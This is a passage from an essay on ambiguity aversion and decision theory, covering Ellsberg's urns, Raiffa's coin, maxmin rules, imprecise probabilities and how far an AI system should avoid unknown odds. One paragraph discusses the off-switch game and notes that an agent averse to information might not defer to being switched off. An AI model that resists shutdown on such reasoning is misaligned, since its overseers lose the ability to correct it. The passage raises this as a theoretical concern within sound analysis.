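Choosing the urn with known odds loses nothing when both bets have the same expected value, so most experiments on language models do not show them making a mistake. The dispute is over whether an AI system should ever accept a lower expected value to get known odds. A neutral system would take an estimated 50% chance of winning over a known 49% chance of the same prize. It could still dislike risk, pay someone to count the balls, or warn a user that its estimate was close to a guess.

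### Raiffa's coin

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa answered Ellsberg in 1961 with a coin. Suppose you may bet on either colour in the unknown urn. Toss a fair coin, and bet on red if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. If the ball is red, you win when the coin landed heads, and if the ball is black, you win when it landed tails. With q as the share of red balls, your chance of winning is

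½ · q + ½ · (1 − q) = ½

Someone who flips a fair coin to choose which of the two colours to bet on has a 50% chance of winning with the unknown urn, whatever its mix. They therefore have no reason to pay more to bet on a known urn with equal numbers of each colour. If only 49 of the known urn's 100 balls win, the coin-flip bet on the unknown urn has the better chance.

Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, raises three problems with the coin-toss argument. One is that the coin works only if you can choose which colour to bet on. Ellsberg's questions fixed the colour, and he noted in a footnote that nobody was "invited to choose both a color and an urn freely". This matters outside the laboratory because an AI system that advises a hospital on a new drug cannot toss a coin and bet on the drug failing.

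Another problem is that the value of tossing a coin to choose a colour can depend on when the ball is drawn. The maxmin agent from the earlier example values a 100-dollar bet on either colour in the unknown urn at 30 dollars. If the coin is tossed first, the agent ends up with one of those bets either way, so the toss is still worth 30 dollars to it. If someone draws the ball first and hides it, the coin gives the agent an even chance of winning whatever the ball's colour, so the agent values the toss at 50 dollars.

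*Randomization and ambiguity perception* (Akita and Nakamura, 2025) goes further and models an agent that dislikes the early toss. Its example has one bet on whether Athens is at least 20°C and another on whether Beijing is. If you know little about either city, tossing a coin to pick your bet still leaves you betting on an unfamiliar city, and you now have to think about both. In the model, narrowing down a set of priors takes effort, and the early toss makes that effort harder to target.

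But if the coin is independent of the urn, the equation above holds in either order. The maxmin agent values the early toss at 30 dollars only because it waits for the coin to land and then values the bet it is left with. If it valued the whole plan in advance, it would value it at 50 dollars. The order therefore matters mainly to an agent that will reconsider after the toss. This raises Saito's remaining problem, commitment. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) notes that an ambiguity-averse agent that sees the coin land will want to keep tossing it, and may end up betting on the known urn after all.

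Commitment should be easier for software than for people, because a program can draw a random number and place the bet in one step, with no chance to change the choice after the draw.

Kuzmics and his co-authors also tested what people choose when someone else commits them to the result of a coin toss. Participants could take a known 49% chance, bet on a colour in an unknown urn, or have the experimenter draw the ball, then toss a coin and bet on the colour it selected. Of 54 people, 37% took the 49% bet and 26% chose the coin. Another group of 56 first watched two videos, one explaining Raiffa's argument and the other explaining that neither side of the coin leads to a bet with known odds. In that group, 23% took the 49% bet and 55% chose the coin. When people could only imagine tossing a coin, 45% took the 49% bet without the videos and 58% with them, though that rise could be due to chance.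 So people seem to accept Raiffa's argument more readily when they don't have to hold themselves to the result.

The coin example is an instance of a general theorem. *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017) and *Dynamic Semi-Consistency* (Bade, 2022) show that if an ambiguity-averse agent can randomise and stick to the outcome, its choices look like those of someone maximising subjective expected utility. Kuzmics (2022) reaches a similar result for investors who can use limit orders, which are instructions to trade only at a set price or better.

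This is weaker than it sounds, because the probabilities that explain the choices can change from one problem to the next. If a maxmin agent can choose between a known 49% chance and a bet on red in the unknown urn, with no bet on black available, it takes the known chance, as if it thought red had less than a 49% chance. If it is offered black instead of red, it takes the known chance again, as if it thought the same of black. Neither choice is objectionable alone, but both times the agent gives up expected winnings to get known odds. Raiffa's argument works against ambiguity aversion only where an agent can take both sides of a bet.

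### Swapping and swapping back

Another argument uses news that arrives between two choices instead of a coin. Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. If the prize is $100, a maxmin agent values the bet on red or yellow at about $33 and the bet on black or yellow at about $67. An agent holding the first bet would therefore pay a dollar to swap it for the second.

Someone then draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the agent has to update, and the usual method is to apply Bayes' rule to each prior separately. If b is the prior chance of black, then

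P(red, given not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + b)

As b rises from 0 to 2/3, the chance of winning the bet the agent gave up falls from 1 to 1/3, and the chance of winning the bet it holds, which is on black, rises from 0 to 2/3. The worst case is now 1/3 for the bet it gave up and 0 for the bet it holds, so the agent pays another dollar to swap back.

| Ball drawn | Keeps the bet on red or yellow | Swaps, and swaps back if not yellow |
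|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $98 |
| Black | $0 | −$2 |
| Yellow | $100 | $99 |

The agent is worse off whatever the colour. The fees could be far higher, since it would pay up to about 33 dollars for each swap. The ordinary costs of changing suppliers or rewriting a plan would be enough to cause such a loss, even without the malicious bookmakers discussed in a later section.

Less extreme agents also fall into the trap, but they lose less money. Suppose the agent is sure that there are between 20 and 40 black balls. A bet on red or yellow is then worth about 56 dollars at worst, and a bet on black or yellow is worth about 67. Once yellow is ruled out, a bet on red is worth about 43 dollars at worst, and a bet on black is worth 40. The agent still swaps twice, but it would pay at most about 3 dollars to swap back.

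An agent with a single prior can't be led to switch bets in this way. Both bets pay the same on yellow, so its choice depends only on whether it thinks red or black is more likely. Learning that the ball is not yellow doesn't change which color it thinks more likely.

### Paying not to be told

A cleverer agent that holds the bet on black or yellow, worth 67 dollars, would foresee that it will swap to red if it hears "not yellow". Learning whether the color is yellow would therefore effectively give it a bet on red or yellow, which is worth 33 dollars. Even if the swap is free, the agent would pay up to about 33 dollars to avoid being told.

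In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information can't lower the expected utility of an agent with one prior, because the agent can always make the same choice it would have made without the information. *Can free evidence be bad* shows that the theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision rules for them.

*When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) describes a more realistic case. A doctor has to decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis, and then learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but the doctor doesn't know which. Suppose one third of such patients have tuberculosis. A doctor who ignores the address and always diagnoses flu is wrong a third of the time. A doctor who updates every prior finds that the chance of tuberculosis at this address could be anything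 from zero to one. Under the worst-case rule, that doctor should then choose the diagnosis by tossing a coin, which is wrong half the time. This happens whatever the address is, so learning it makes the doctor's diagnoses less accurate.

Grünwald and Halpern conclude that it is often sensible to ignore such information. That is fair advice for someone who uses the worst-case rule. But a neutral doctor with no view about the neighbourhoods would read the address, keep the estimate at one third and diagnose flu. The doctor would also be ready to use the address as soon as some data became available.

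An aversion to information would also be worrying in an AI system because it could make the system less willing to be switched off. In the model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let that person switch it off, because it can learn from the person's decision. The reasoning is directly analogous to the theorem that free information never has negative value. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, objects that AI agents might not value learning, in which case they might not defer. An agent that updates each of its priors and judges its options by the worst of them would sometimes not value learning.

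### Is any of this irrational?

The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein built a general critique on examples like these in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), and worked through the details in an earlier version, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008). They take their test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler, the inventors of maxmin. Under this test, a choice is rational if the person who made it would not regret it after seeing it analysed. Ellsberg's choices look sensible one at a time, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people should be embarrassed to learn where those choices lead, just as they are when they learn that they have rated an event as less likely than one of its special cases.

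Al-Najjar and Weinstein find the aversion to information especially odd. People usually defend ambiguity aversion as a response to a lack of reliable information, so one would expect ambiguity-averse people to value information more than others do. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that ambiguity aversion is a habit that serves people well against opponents who can set the odds, and that people carry it into experiments where nobody can.

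Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replied in the same journal issue. (The title comes from a Meat Loaf song.) The three things are:

- full freedom to be averse to ambiguity, in Ellsberg's problems and elsewhere;
- consequentialism, which means choosing only by what can still happen;
- dynamic consistency, which means carrying out the plan that looked best at the start.

No agent can have all three. Siniscalchi agrees that an agent that blunders into the two swaps is irrational, but he denies that the agent that refuses the news is averse to information. In his view, it pays to avoid the news because hearing it would also hand the decision to a later self with different preferences. If it could commit to keeping the bet on black or yellow, the news could never hurt it. In a variation on the example, the information is useful, so an agent that could commit would gain from it. For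 an agent that can't commit, that gain exactly cancels the loss from handing over the decision.

On this view, paying to avoid information is like a smoker throwing away a packet of cigarettes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had already rejected the comparison, arguing that a craving is physical, whereas people can drop a decision rule if they don't like its results. Siniscalchi answers that if people still have these preferences after thinking them over, the preferences are simply theirs, and theorists who object are expressing their own tastes.

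The smoker analogy is a reasonable defence of people, but a much weaker defence of an AI system, because the designer chooses the system's preferences. A designer who could build an agent whose earlier and later choices agree needs a reason to build one whose choices conflict. The analogy doesn't provide that reason, though caution might.

Klaus Nehring, who also replied in that issue, departs further from the standard theory. He proposes that a rational agent should aim for choices that hold up across its priors rather than avoid ambiguity. Which choices hold up depends on the options available, so such an agent may legitimately break the usual consistency conditions. He considers ambiguity aversion only a "semi-rational" response, which appears when we force the agent to be consistent.

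### What the escapes cost

In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues asked people to make choices about a version of the three-colour urn before and after a signal. Most ambiguity-neutral people satisfied both conditions. Most ambiguity-averse people satisfied consequentialism, which generally means giving up dynamic consistency. They based their choices on what could still happen, as the agent with the two swaps does. If an AI system copied them, its designers would have to deliberately add a way to avoid that agent's problem.

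The agent can commit to a plan, deciding at the start to hold the bet on black or yellow whatever it hears. It pays for one swap, refuses the other, and has no reason to avoid the news. But once it knows that the ball is not yellow, it must keep a bet that it values at nothing when it could have one worth 33 dollars. It also has to work out its response to every possible piece of news in advance. An agent with a single prior can wait and respond only to the news that arrives. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that this may be exponentially easier when there are many branches.

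Commitment also makes Raiffa's coin relevant again, because an agent that can commit to any plan can commit to following a coin toss. The theorem then applies, and the agent's choices in any one problem look like those of an expected-utility maximiser. Bade's compromise is an agent that sticks to its plan after news about the world, but not after a coin toss. It benefits from information and still prefers the known urn. But it is deliberately inconsistent about coins, since it can see that the coin would give it a better plan and knows that it wouldn't follow that plan.

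Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider found a condition on the set of priors, called rectangularity, under which updating each prior never gives an agent reason to change the plan it made before the news. Under this condition, combining one prior's probabilities for the news with another prior's beliefs after the news must give a prior that is also in the set.

Ellsberg's urn fails this condition. If there are no black balls, the chance that the ball is not yellow is 1/3. If there are 60 black balls, the chance that a ball known not to be yellow is red is also 1/3. Multiplying these two chances gives red a chance of 1/9, although the agent knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red. If we add all such combinations to the set, the chance of red runs from 1/9 to 1. The bet on red or yellow is still worth 33 dollars, but the bet on black or yellow now falls to zero, so the agent never wants to swap.

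That solves the problem by discarding what the agent knew about the urn, and the agent no longer makes Ellsberg's second choice. The set also has to fit the information the agent will receive. If the agent were going to learn whether the ball is red, the original set would have been fine. According to Siniscalchi, this approach is the most popular in applications, where the modeller usually knows what information will arrive and when, but an AI system working in an open environment would not know this.

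**Keeping track of ruled-out branches.** Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed that the agent update in whatever way preserves its original plan. In the example, the agent throws out every prior with fewer than 15 black balls. After it learns "not yellow", red and black each have a worst-case probability of 1/3, so it has no reason to swap back. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents discussed later, also keeps track of ruled-out branches.

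But nothing about the ball justifies throwing those priors out. Al-Najjar and Weinstein illustrate this with a sunk-cost example, which the same urn can reproduce. The agent can bet on red or on black, and before learning whether the ball is yellow, it can also buy an extra prize of 100 dollars on yellow. If the extra prize costs 30 dollars, the agent buys it, because betting on black with the extra prize is worth 67 − 30 = 37 dollars and betting on red alone is worth only 33. When it learns that the ball is not yellow, it bets on black, as planned. If the extra prize costs 40 dollars, the agent doesn't buy it, and after the same news it bets on red. The only difference is the 30 dollars it has already spent in the first case.

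Siniscalchi thinks the sunk cost is a distraction, because the price only affects which plan the agent adopts. But he also dislikes the rule, and his own example is a stronger objection to it. Suppose the urn holds 30 red balls and at most 30 black ones, and the agent learns that the ball drawn is not yellow. If yellow carried a prize, planning to bet on black in this case was as good as any other plan. The rule leaves an agent with that plan a single prior, on which red and black are equally common, so it sees no ambiguity. If yellow carried no prize, the best plan was to bet on red, and the agent keeps every prior. The agent's uncertainty about red and black therefore depends on a prize it can no longer win, which seems a serious concern for a system that is supposed to report its uncertainty to people.

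Because of these problems, a designer who adds even a little ambiguity aversion to a standard agent must also change how it plans, learns or updates. A neutral agent gets consistent plans and useful information from one rule. These problems don't prove that ambiguity aversion is irrational.

### Many small choices

The swaps depend on a particular sequence of offers. A simpler argument applies to any system that makes many decisions. Suppose an AI purchasing agent makes 10,000 choices, each between a known 48% chance of saving $10 and an unfamiliar option that it thinks has a 50% chance of saving the same amount. The typical respondent in Dimmock and Kouwenberg's survey, with a matching probability of 47%, would take the known chance every time. That costs an average of 20 cents per choice, or $2,000 in total.

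After 100 choices, luck could easily hide the loss, and the cautious agent would have about a 36% chance of being ahead. After 10,000, its chance would be about one in 400. Few people face the same kind of gamble 10,000 times, but a widely used model could do so in a day. So a premium that hardly matters for a person could lead to large losses for an AI system.

The calculation assumes that the agent's estimates are right on average, which is easy to check when results come back. If options that it rated at 50% succeed only 44% of the time, it should lower its estimates. It will then choose the option with a known 48% chance, without needing a dislike of unknown odds. An agent that always avoids unfamiliar options never collects the data needed to check its estimates of them.

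The calculation also assumes that the outcomes are independent. If all 10,000 unfamiliar options rely on the same untested supplier, they might all have a 25% chance of success or all have a 75% chance. The agent would save about 25,000 dollars or about 75,000, compared with a fairly safe 48,000 from the known options. Many people would reasonably take the 48,000. But ordinary risk aversion is enough to explain that choice, and an agent that is neutral about unknown odds can be as risk averse as its owner likes.

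The unknown urn can be the better choice when the bet is repeated. Suppose the agent bets on a series of draws from the same urn, seeing each ball and then putting it back. It bets on whichever colour has come up more often so far, and tosses a coin if they are level. Whatever the mix, its chance of winning is never below 50% on any draw, because the more common colour is at least as likely as the other to be in the lead. If 75% of the balls are one colour, its chance of winning reaches about 73% by the eleventh draw. Even a maxmin agent should prefer this to a known 48% chance on each draw, provided that it judges the run as a whole rather than bet by bet.

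An AI that makes many decisions gains nothing from that volume when it faces a single large decision that nobody can repeat, hedge or learn from. A neutral agent can then rely only on its best estimate, which may be poor, and its attitude to risk.

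## The case for caution as a principle of rational choice

A neutral agent needs a best estimate of every probability that matters to its decision. Philosophers and economists who defend caution on principle reply that the evidence sometimes doesn't support one. They argue that an agent's opinions shouldn't be more precise than its evidence justifies, and that an agent with imprecise opinions may reasonably prefer options that depend less on what it doesn't know. Neither claim relies on what people actually choose.

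### Beliefs as imprecise as the evidence

In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. If you estimate the chance that the next object will be toothpaste, 54% seems no better than 18% or 91%. A more powerful brain wouldn't help, because the evidence is too thin. A natural conclusion, which many philosophers accept but Elga rejects, is that your probability should be a range, such as 10% to 80%.

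Isaac Levi argued that giving a definite number can be "unwarranted and arbitrary". Peter Walley held that when there is little evidence, probabilities should be imprecise "to reflect the lack of information". James Joyce held that an agent should keep every probability distribution that its evidence does not rule out, and that the spread among them should reflect how indefinite the evidence is. This provides a justification for the set of priors in the maxmin rule.

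A single probability does not show how much evidence supports it. Heads seems to deserve a probability of one half both for a coin that is known to be fair and has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses, and for a coin of unknown bias that nobody has tossed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the difference between the coins as one in the weight of the evidence, meaning how much there is, rather than its balance.

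An ambiguity-neutral agent can distinguish a coin of unknown bias from a fair coin by what it expects to learn from tossing each. If it considers every bias equally likely for the unknown coin, seeing one head raises its probability of heads on that coin's next toss from 1/2 to 2/3, while the fair coin's stays at 1/2. But before any toss, both have a 1/2 probability of heads, so the agent has no reason to prefer a single bet on the fair coin.

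The usual way to assign probabilities without evidence is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, but the answer then depends on how you describe them. Suppose a lorry takes between one and two hours to drive 60 kilometres. If all times in that range are equally likely, there is a one-third chance that its average speed was above 45 km/h. If all speeds from 30 to 60 km/h are equally likely, the chance is one half. The encyclopedia gives a similar example from climate science, involving how long ice stays in a cloud and how fast it falls.

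Ellsberg's two-urn problem is a weak example for this argument because red and black are symmetrical. Elga points out that you should be very nearly 50% confident that the number of people born in 1984 was even, although you have almost no evidence. The same could be true of drawing red from the unknown urn. The argument is stronger for a new technology or a foreign government's intentions, where there is no such symmetry.

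A set of priors also lets an agent suspend judgement. If the lowest probability in the set is 30% for an event and 30% for its opposite, the remaining 40% measures how much the evidence leaves undecided. For a maxmin agent, this remainder equals A in the test proposed earlier for language models, because the agent's matching probabilities are those lowest values.

### Elga's two bets

Imprecise beliefs still have to guide choices, and Elga argues there is no good account of how they could. Suppose someone offers you two bets on rain, one right after the other. With Bet A, you lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it doesn't. With Bet B, you win $15 if it rains and lose $10 if it doesn't. You know both offers are coming and learn nothing about the weather in between.

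Taking both bets guarantees a gain of 5 dollars, so it makes no sense to refuse both. An agent with a single probability would never refuse both, because bet A is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60%, and bet B if it is above 40%. But if your probability runs from 10% to 80%, each bet loses money on average under some probabilities in that range, so it seems reasonable to refuse each one.

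Elga considers several ways to avoid this. You could use the midpoint of your range, 45%, but then a ticket that pays 100 dollars if it rains would be worth exactly 45 dollars to you. It is odd for evidence that can't justify an exact probability to justify an exact price. You could instead plan to take bet B if you refuse bet A. But Elga sees no reason why refusing bet A should change your decision about bet B if you care only about money.

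Levi had considered a similar case and accepted that an agent may rely on one prior for the first decision and another for the second. This position is hard to defend when the decisions are seconds apart and the gain is certain.

Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's objection fails if imprecise belief is a kind of vagueness, like the vagueness of "tall". On one common theory, a vague claim is definitely true if it is true on every way of making it precise. Every precise probability of rain favours at least one of the bets, so refusing both is definitely a mistake, even if neither refusal is definitely a mistake by itself. But this version of the reply does not support ambiguity aversion, because no precise probability fits Ellsberg's pattern of strict preferences either, so that pattern would definitely be a mistake too.

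Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend maxmin itself against Elga. The rule can handle his example, provided the agent looks ahead and counts the bets it already holds. On its own, bet A is worth −5 dollars at worst and bet B is worth −7.50, so a maxmin agent refuses either bet if it is the only one on offer. But if the agent already holds bet A, adding bet B turns a worst case of −5 dollars into a certain gain of 5. An agent that looks ahead will therefore take both, though it would refuse both if it judged each bet in isolation.

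This doesn't remove the problem that arises when an agent learns something between choices, although Bradley and Stefánsson point out in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that similar considerations apply to preferences for fairness. A maxmin agent also still has an exact maximum price for the rain ticket, which is 10 dollars.

Imprecise forecasts are also hard to grade. A strictly proper scoring rule grades forecasts so that forecasters expect their best score only if they report what they believe. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, use a theorem that no such rule exists for imprecise probabilities. They conclude that Joyce can't consistently hold both that accuracy makes beliefs rational and that rational beliefs can be imprecise. The theorem also affects AI developers, who can use proper scores to reward a model for honest single probabilities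 but have no equivalent for ranges.

Carr (2019) suggests that agents keep precise probabilities but be uncertain about which ones their evidence supports. An ambiguity-neutral agent could then acknowledge that its evidence is poor, so the case for caution also needs an argument about how agents should choose.

### From hedging to the worst case

The best-known argument about choice starts from axioms. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986), the working paper behind their 1989 article, Gilboa and Schmeidler keep most of the standard ones. The agent can rank any two options, and its rankings don't go in circles. An option that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. A technical condition also rules out sudden jumps in preference.

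Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the independence axiom, which plays the role of Savage's sure-thing principle in their framework. The axiom requires that if you prefer option f to option g, you also prefer a mixture of f and h to the same mixture of g and h, whatever h is. In each state, a half-and-half mixture of two options gives you an equal chance of receiving what either one pays in that state. They apply the axiom only when h pays the same in every state.

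Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the full axiom ignores hedging. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a bet on red and a bet on black in the unknown urn. Mixing the bet on red with itself changes nothing, but mixing it with the bet on black, by tossing Raiffa's coin after the draw, means the chance of winning no longer depends on what is in the urn. Full independence still requires the agent to be indifferent between these two mixtures. They therefore add an axiom called uncertainty aversion: if an agent is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

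The maxmin rule follows from these axioms. Suppose that utility equals dollars, and that an agent values a 100-dollar bet on red at 30 dollars and the same bet on black at 30. The weaker independence axiom implies that adding a sure amount to an option adds that amount to its value, and that scaling the payoffs scales the value. An option that pays 80 dollars on red and 20 on black is a sure 20 dollars plus six tenths of the bet on red, so its value is

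20 + 0.6 × 30 = 38

A maxmin agent with a range of 30% to 70% for red gets the same answer from its worst case:

0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 38

The preference for hedging is why the rule uses the worst case rather than the best. The half-and-half mixture of the two bets is worth 50 dollars. If the agent valued each bet at 60 dollars, the mixture would be worse than either bet, which would violate the axiom. With more than two states, the proof uses the fact that a function that values mixtures in this way is the minimum of a family of averages, each with its own probabilities.

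The theorem describes how an agent that values hedging will behave if it also accepts the other axioms. It doesn't give a reason to value hedging, and the axioms don't require the set of priors to match the evidence.

### Choices that nobody can justify

In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) try to supply that reason. They ask for the probability that all cydophines are abordites, two words that mean nothing to the reader. You could pick 72.3% and obey Savage's axioms from then on, but the number would still have no basis. Someone who is certain that smoking is harmless can also obey the axioms, despite the medical evidence. Gilboa and colleagues compare the axioms to the moral principle of treating equals equally, which is compatible with treating everyone badly. They think a rational agent must also be able to justify its beliefs.

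Gilboa and colleagues give the example of a government deciding whether to attack a country that may soon have nuclear weapons. Experts disagree about how likely the country is to get them. Suppose that a probability of 90% would favour war and 20% would favour peace. A government that picked 90% because Savage's axioms require some number would have a consistent policy, but no good reason to go to war. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that there may be no perfectly rational choice in such cases, and that giving up some consistency can be more reasonable than inventing a probability.

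They also argue that consistency matters less in some problems than in others. In the three-colour problem, the sure-thing principle concerns what happens if the ball is yellow, and anyone can check whether it is. To apply the principle to two urns, a theorist has to imagine drawing from both and consider the event that one ball is red and the other black. The bettor draws from only one urn and will never know whether this event happened. Important decisions are often like this. For example, a president who goes to war never finds out what peace would have brought.

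The argument's weakness is that a range can be as arbitrary as a single number. A government that can't justify 90% may not be able to justify "between 20% and 90%" either, and its decision could depend on those limits. The argument is more convincing when any reasonable range would lead to the same choice.

### Valuing a chance for its own sake

Another defence of Ellsberg's choices doesn't need imprecise beliefs. Richard Bradley (2016), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the value of chances*, argues that people can value a chance of something good for its own sake, and that the value of a chance need not rise in proportion to its size. Going from no chance to a one-third chance may matter more to someone than going from two thirds to certainty.

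Bradley illustrates this with a small version of the three-colour urn. It holds one red ball and two others, which may both be black, both be yellow, or be one of each. The table shows each bet's chance of winning. For the last column, I assume that the three mixes are equally likely and that the value of a chance is its square root.

| Bet | Two black | One of each | Two yellow | Average chance | Average value |
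|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.58 |
| Black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.46 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.82 |

This agent picks the bet on red and then the bet on black or yellow, as most people do, while using a single probability for each mix. The formula is a special case of the smooth ambiguity rule, but Bradley interprets its curve as the value someone places on chances, not as a reaction to missing information. On his view, losing a bet that you had some chance of winning is different from losing one that was hopeless. Savage's theory still holds if the description of each outcome includes the chance you had of winning. However, his view requires giving up John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's principle that a one-third chance of a prize is worth a third as much as the prize.

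The two interpretations make different predictions about bets on the contents of the urn. Suppose you win 100 dollars if both of the other balls are black. The urn's contents settle whether you win, so your chance of winning is either zero or one. The value of the chances in between is irrelevant, so Bradley's agent shows no ambiguity aversion, but someone who dislikes missing information should still avoid the bet.

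Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, object that Bradley rescues the sure-thing principle by describing outcomes so finely that the principle no longer applies. They prefer to label each payoff with the chance of drawing a ball of that colour, rather than the chance of winning the bet. With their labels, the bets on red and black have the same outcome when the ball is yellow, so Ellsberg's choices break the principle again. Bradley's labels seem closer to what a bettor cares about, but the worry remains that a theorist could excuse almost any choice by adding detail to the outcomes.

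Even if Bradley is right, he shows only that ambiguity aversion is permissible. He thinks no attitude to uncertain chances is especially rational or irrational, so his account gives a designer no reason to build ambiguity aversion into an AI system.

### How wide a range, and why the worst case?

An agent that follows Joyce's advice and keeps every prior that the evidence doesn't exclude may never learn anything. If its set contains every possible prior about a coin, some of them will respond so little to evidence that they still put the probability of heads close to 0% or 100% after any number of tosses. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Seamus Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that a large class of imprecise beliefs avoids it.

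A simple example shows how an agent can start with a very wide range and still learn. Give each prior the weight of two imaginary tosses, divided between heads and tails in any proportion. After h heads in n real tosses, the probability of heads runs from

h / (n + 2) to (h + 2) / (n + 2)

The range is 0% to 100% at the start, 25% to 75% after one head and one tail, and 49% to 51% after 49 of each. This avoids an arbitrary starting probability, but someone still has to make an arbitrary choice about the number of imaginary tosses, which determines the speed of learning. With ten imaginary tosses instead of two, the range after 49 of each would be about 45% to 55%.

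An agent that prefers an option only when every prior favours it can also be left with no basis for choosing if its range of priors is very wide. Some people use imprecise probabilities to argue that altruists have no impartial justification for preferring any action to another. A 2026 forum post, *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, avoids this conclusion by agreeing with Elga that subjective probabilities should be precise.

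Maxmin always gives an answer, but a single prior can decide it. Suppose an old treatment is certain to cure 50 of 100 patients. A new one would cure 90 on average under almost every prior in the set, but 49 under the most pessimistic. Maxmin picks the old treatment, but would pick the new one if the set were slightly smaller.

Defenders of maxmin can reply that the set of probabilities need not contain every probability the agent considers possible. Suppose an agent thinks the share of red balls could be anything from 10% to 90%, and gives the worst case a weight of 0.75 and the best case 0.25. It values a 100-dollar bet on red at 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 90 = 30 dollars, and in any two-colour bet it makes the same choices as a maxmin agent with a range of 30% to 70%. So maxmin can describe moderate caution. But the narrower range then reflects the agent's attitude as well as its evidence, and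 the arguments of Levi, Walley and Joyce cannot explain why the range has those limits.

The smooth rule weights each prior by its plausibility, so one far-fetched prior cannot determine the choice by itself. However, those weights also imply a single overall probability for every event, and these philosophers said the evidence could not support one.

### When doing nothing is also ambiguous

Ellsberg's problems always include a bet with known odds, but many real decisions have no such option. Gilboa and colleagues describe a health official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine prevents deaths from a virus but can itself cause deaths, and nobody knows the probability of death with or without it.

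Suppose that, for every million babies, the virus would kill between 10 and 100 without the vaccine, and between 20 and 60 would die with it. One approach is to keep the current practice unless there is good reason to change it. Officials with the same evidence would then continue to offer the vaccine if they already do, and otherwise leave it out. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that relying on defaults can legitimise a bias towards the status quo.

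The worst-case approach recommends the vaccine to both officials, because 60 deaths are fewer than 100. But if the highest estimate for the vaccine rose from 60 to 110, the recommendation would reverse, even if the most likely number of deaths had not changed.

Caution about probabilities is also different from avoiding drastic action. In the example of the suspected weapons programme, the worst case under peace might be a nuclear attack, and a government following the maxmin rule could start a war to prevent it. An AI system that monitors a power grid faces a similar problem on a smaller scale. Shutting down a line, waiting and calling an engineer can all have consequences with unknown odds, so the system can't treat waiting as the option with known odds.

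If the options are equally ambiguous, caution may make no difference. Suppose two untested suppliers have estimated success rates of 60% and 50%, and each estimate could be wrong by 20 points in either direction. Their worst cases are 40% and 30%, so a maxmin agent and an ambiguity-neutral agent both pick the first supplier.

### Where principle and human choices differ

An agent that is cautious on principle would not choose like a typical person. The American survey described earlier estimated both how much ambiguity respondents perceived and how much they disliked it. The table compares the respondents' average answers with the matching probabilities of a maxmin agent that perceives as much ambiguity as they did.

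| Neutral chance of a gain | Maxmin agent's range | Maxmin agent's matching probability | Average respondent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% to 46% | 6% | 24.1% |
| 50% | 30% to 70% | 30% | 48.2% |
| 90% | 54% to 94% | 54% | 71.0% |

If the known urn offers only a 10% chance of a gain, the maxmin agent takes it, while the average respondent prefers the unknown urn. For the other gains, both lean towards known odds, but the maxmin agent would give up far more to get them.

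Maxmin agents and the survey's respondents also differ over losses. Suppose the known urn carries a 50% chance of losing 100 dollars, and the chance for the unknown urn is somewhere between 30% and 70%. A maxmin agent assumes the worst, so it treats the unknown urn as an average loss of 70 dollars and takes the known urn, where the average loss is 50. The survey's respondents slightly favored the unknown urn. Richard Bradley counts such findings against the idea that people simply dislike missing information, since just as much information is missing when they stand to lose. His own account can fit these findings, because people may value chances of losses differently from chances of gains. But it doesn't explain why people prefer the unknown urn when a gain is unlikely. If small chances are especially valuable, as he suggests, a known one-in-ten chance should be better than an uncertain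 chance that averages one in ten.

A developer who accepts the principled case for caution has a reason not to train a system to copy human choices. Such a system would prefer unknown odds to known ones for unlikely gains, and often for losses, whereas a maxmin agent would avoid unknown odds in both cases.

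## The case for following the attitude of the person served

A maxmin system would avoid unknown odds even for a client who enjoys them, and a neutral system would accept them even for a client who can't stand them, because the designer has settled the right attitude to ambiguity in advance. On the third view, the system should adopt the attitude of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, and take the chances that the principal would take.

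### Representatives and tools

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) work through this argument for attitudes to risk in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*. In their example, Nate and Kate are each choosing between a popular restaurant that doesn't take reservations and a mediocre one that does. Both like the popular restaurant more than twice as much, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table there. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books the mediocre restaurant. To plan dinner for each of them, an AI assistant would need to know how they feel about taking chances, as well as their tastes and the probabilities.

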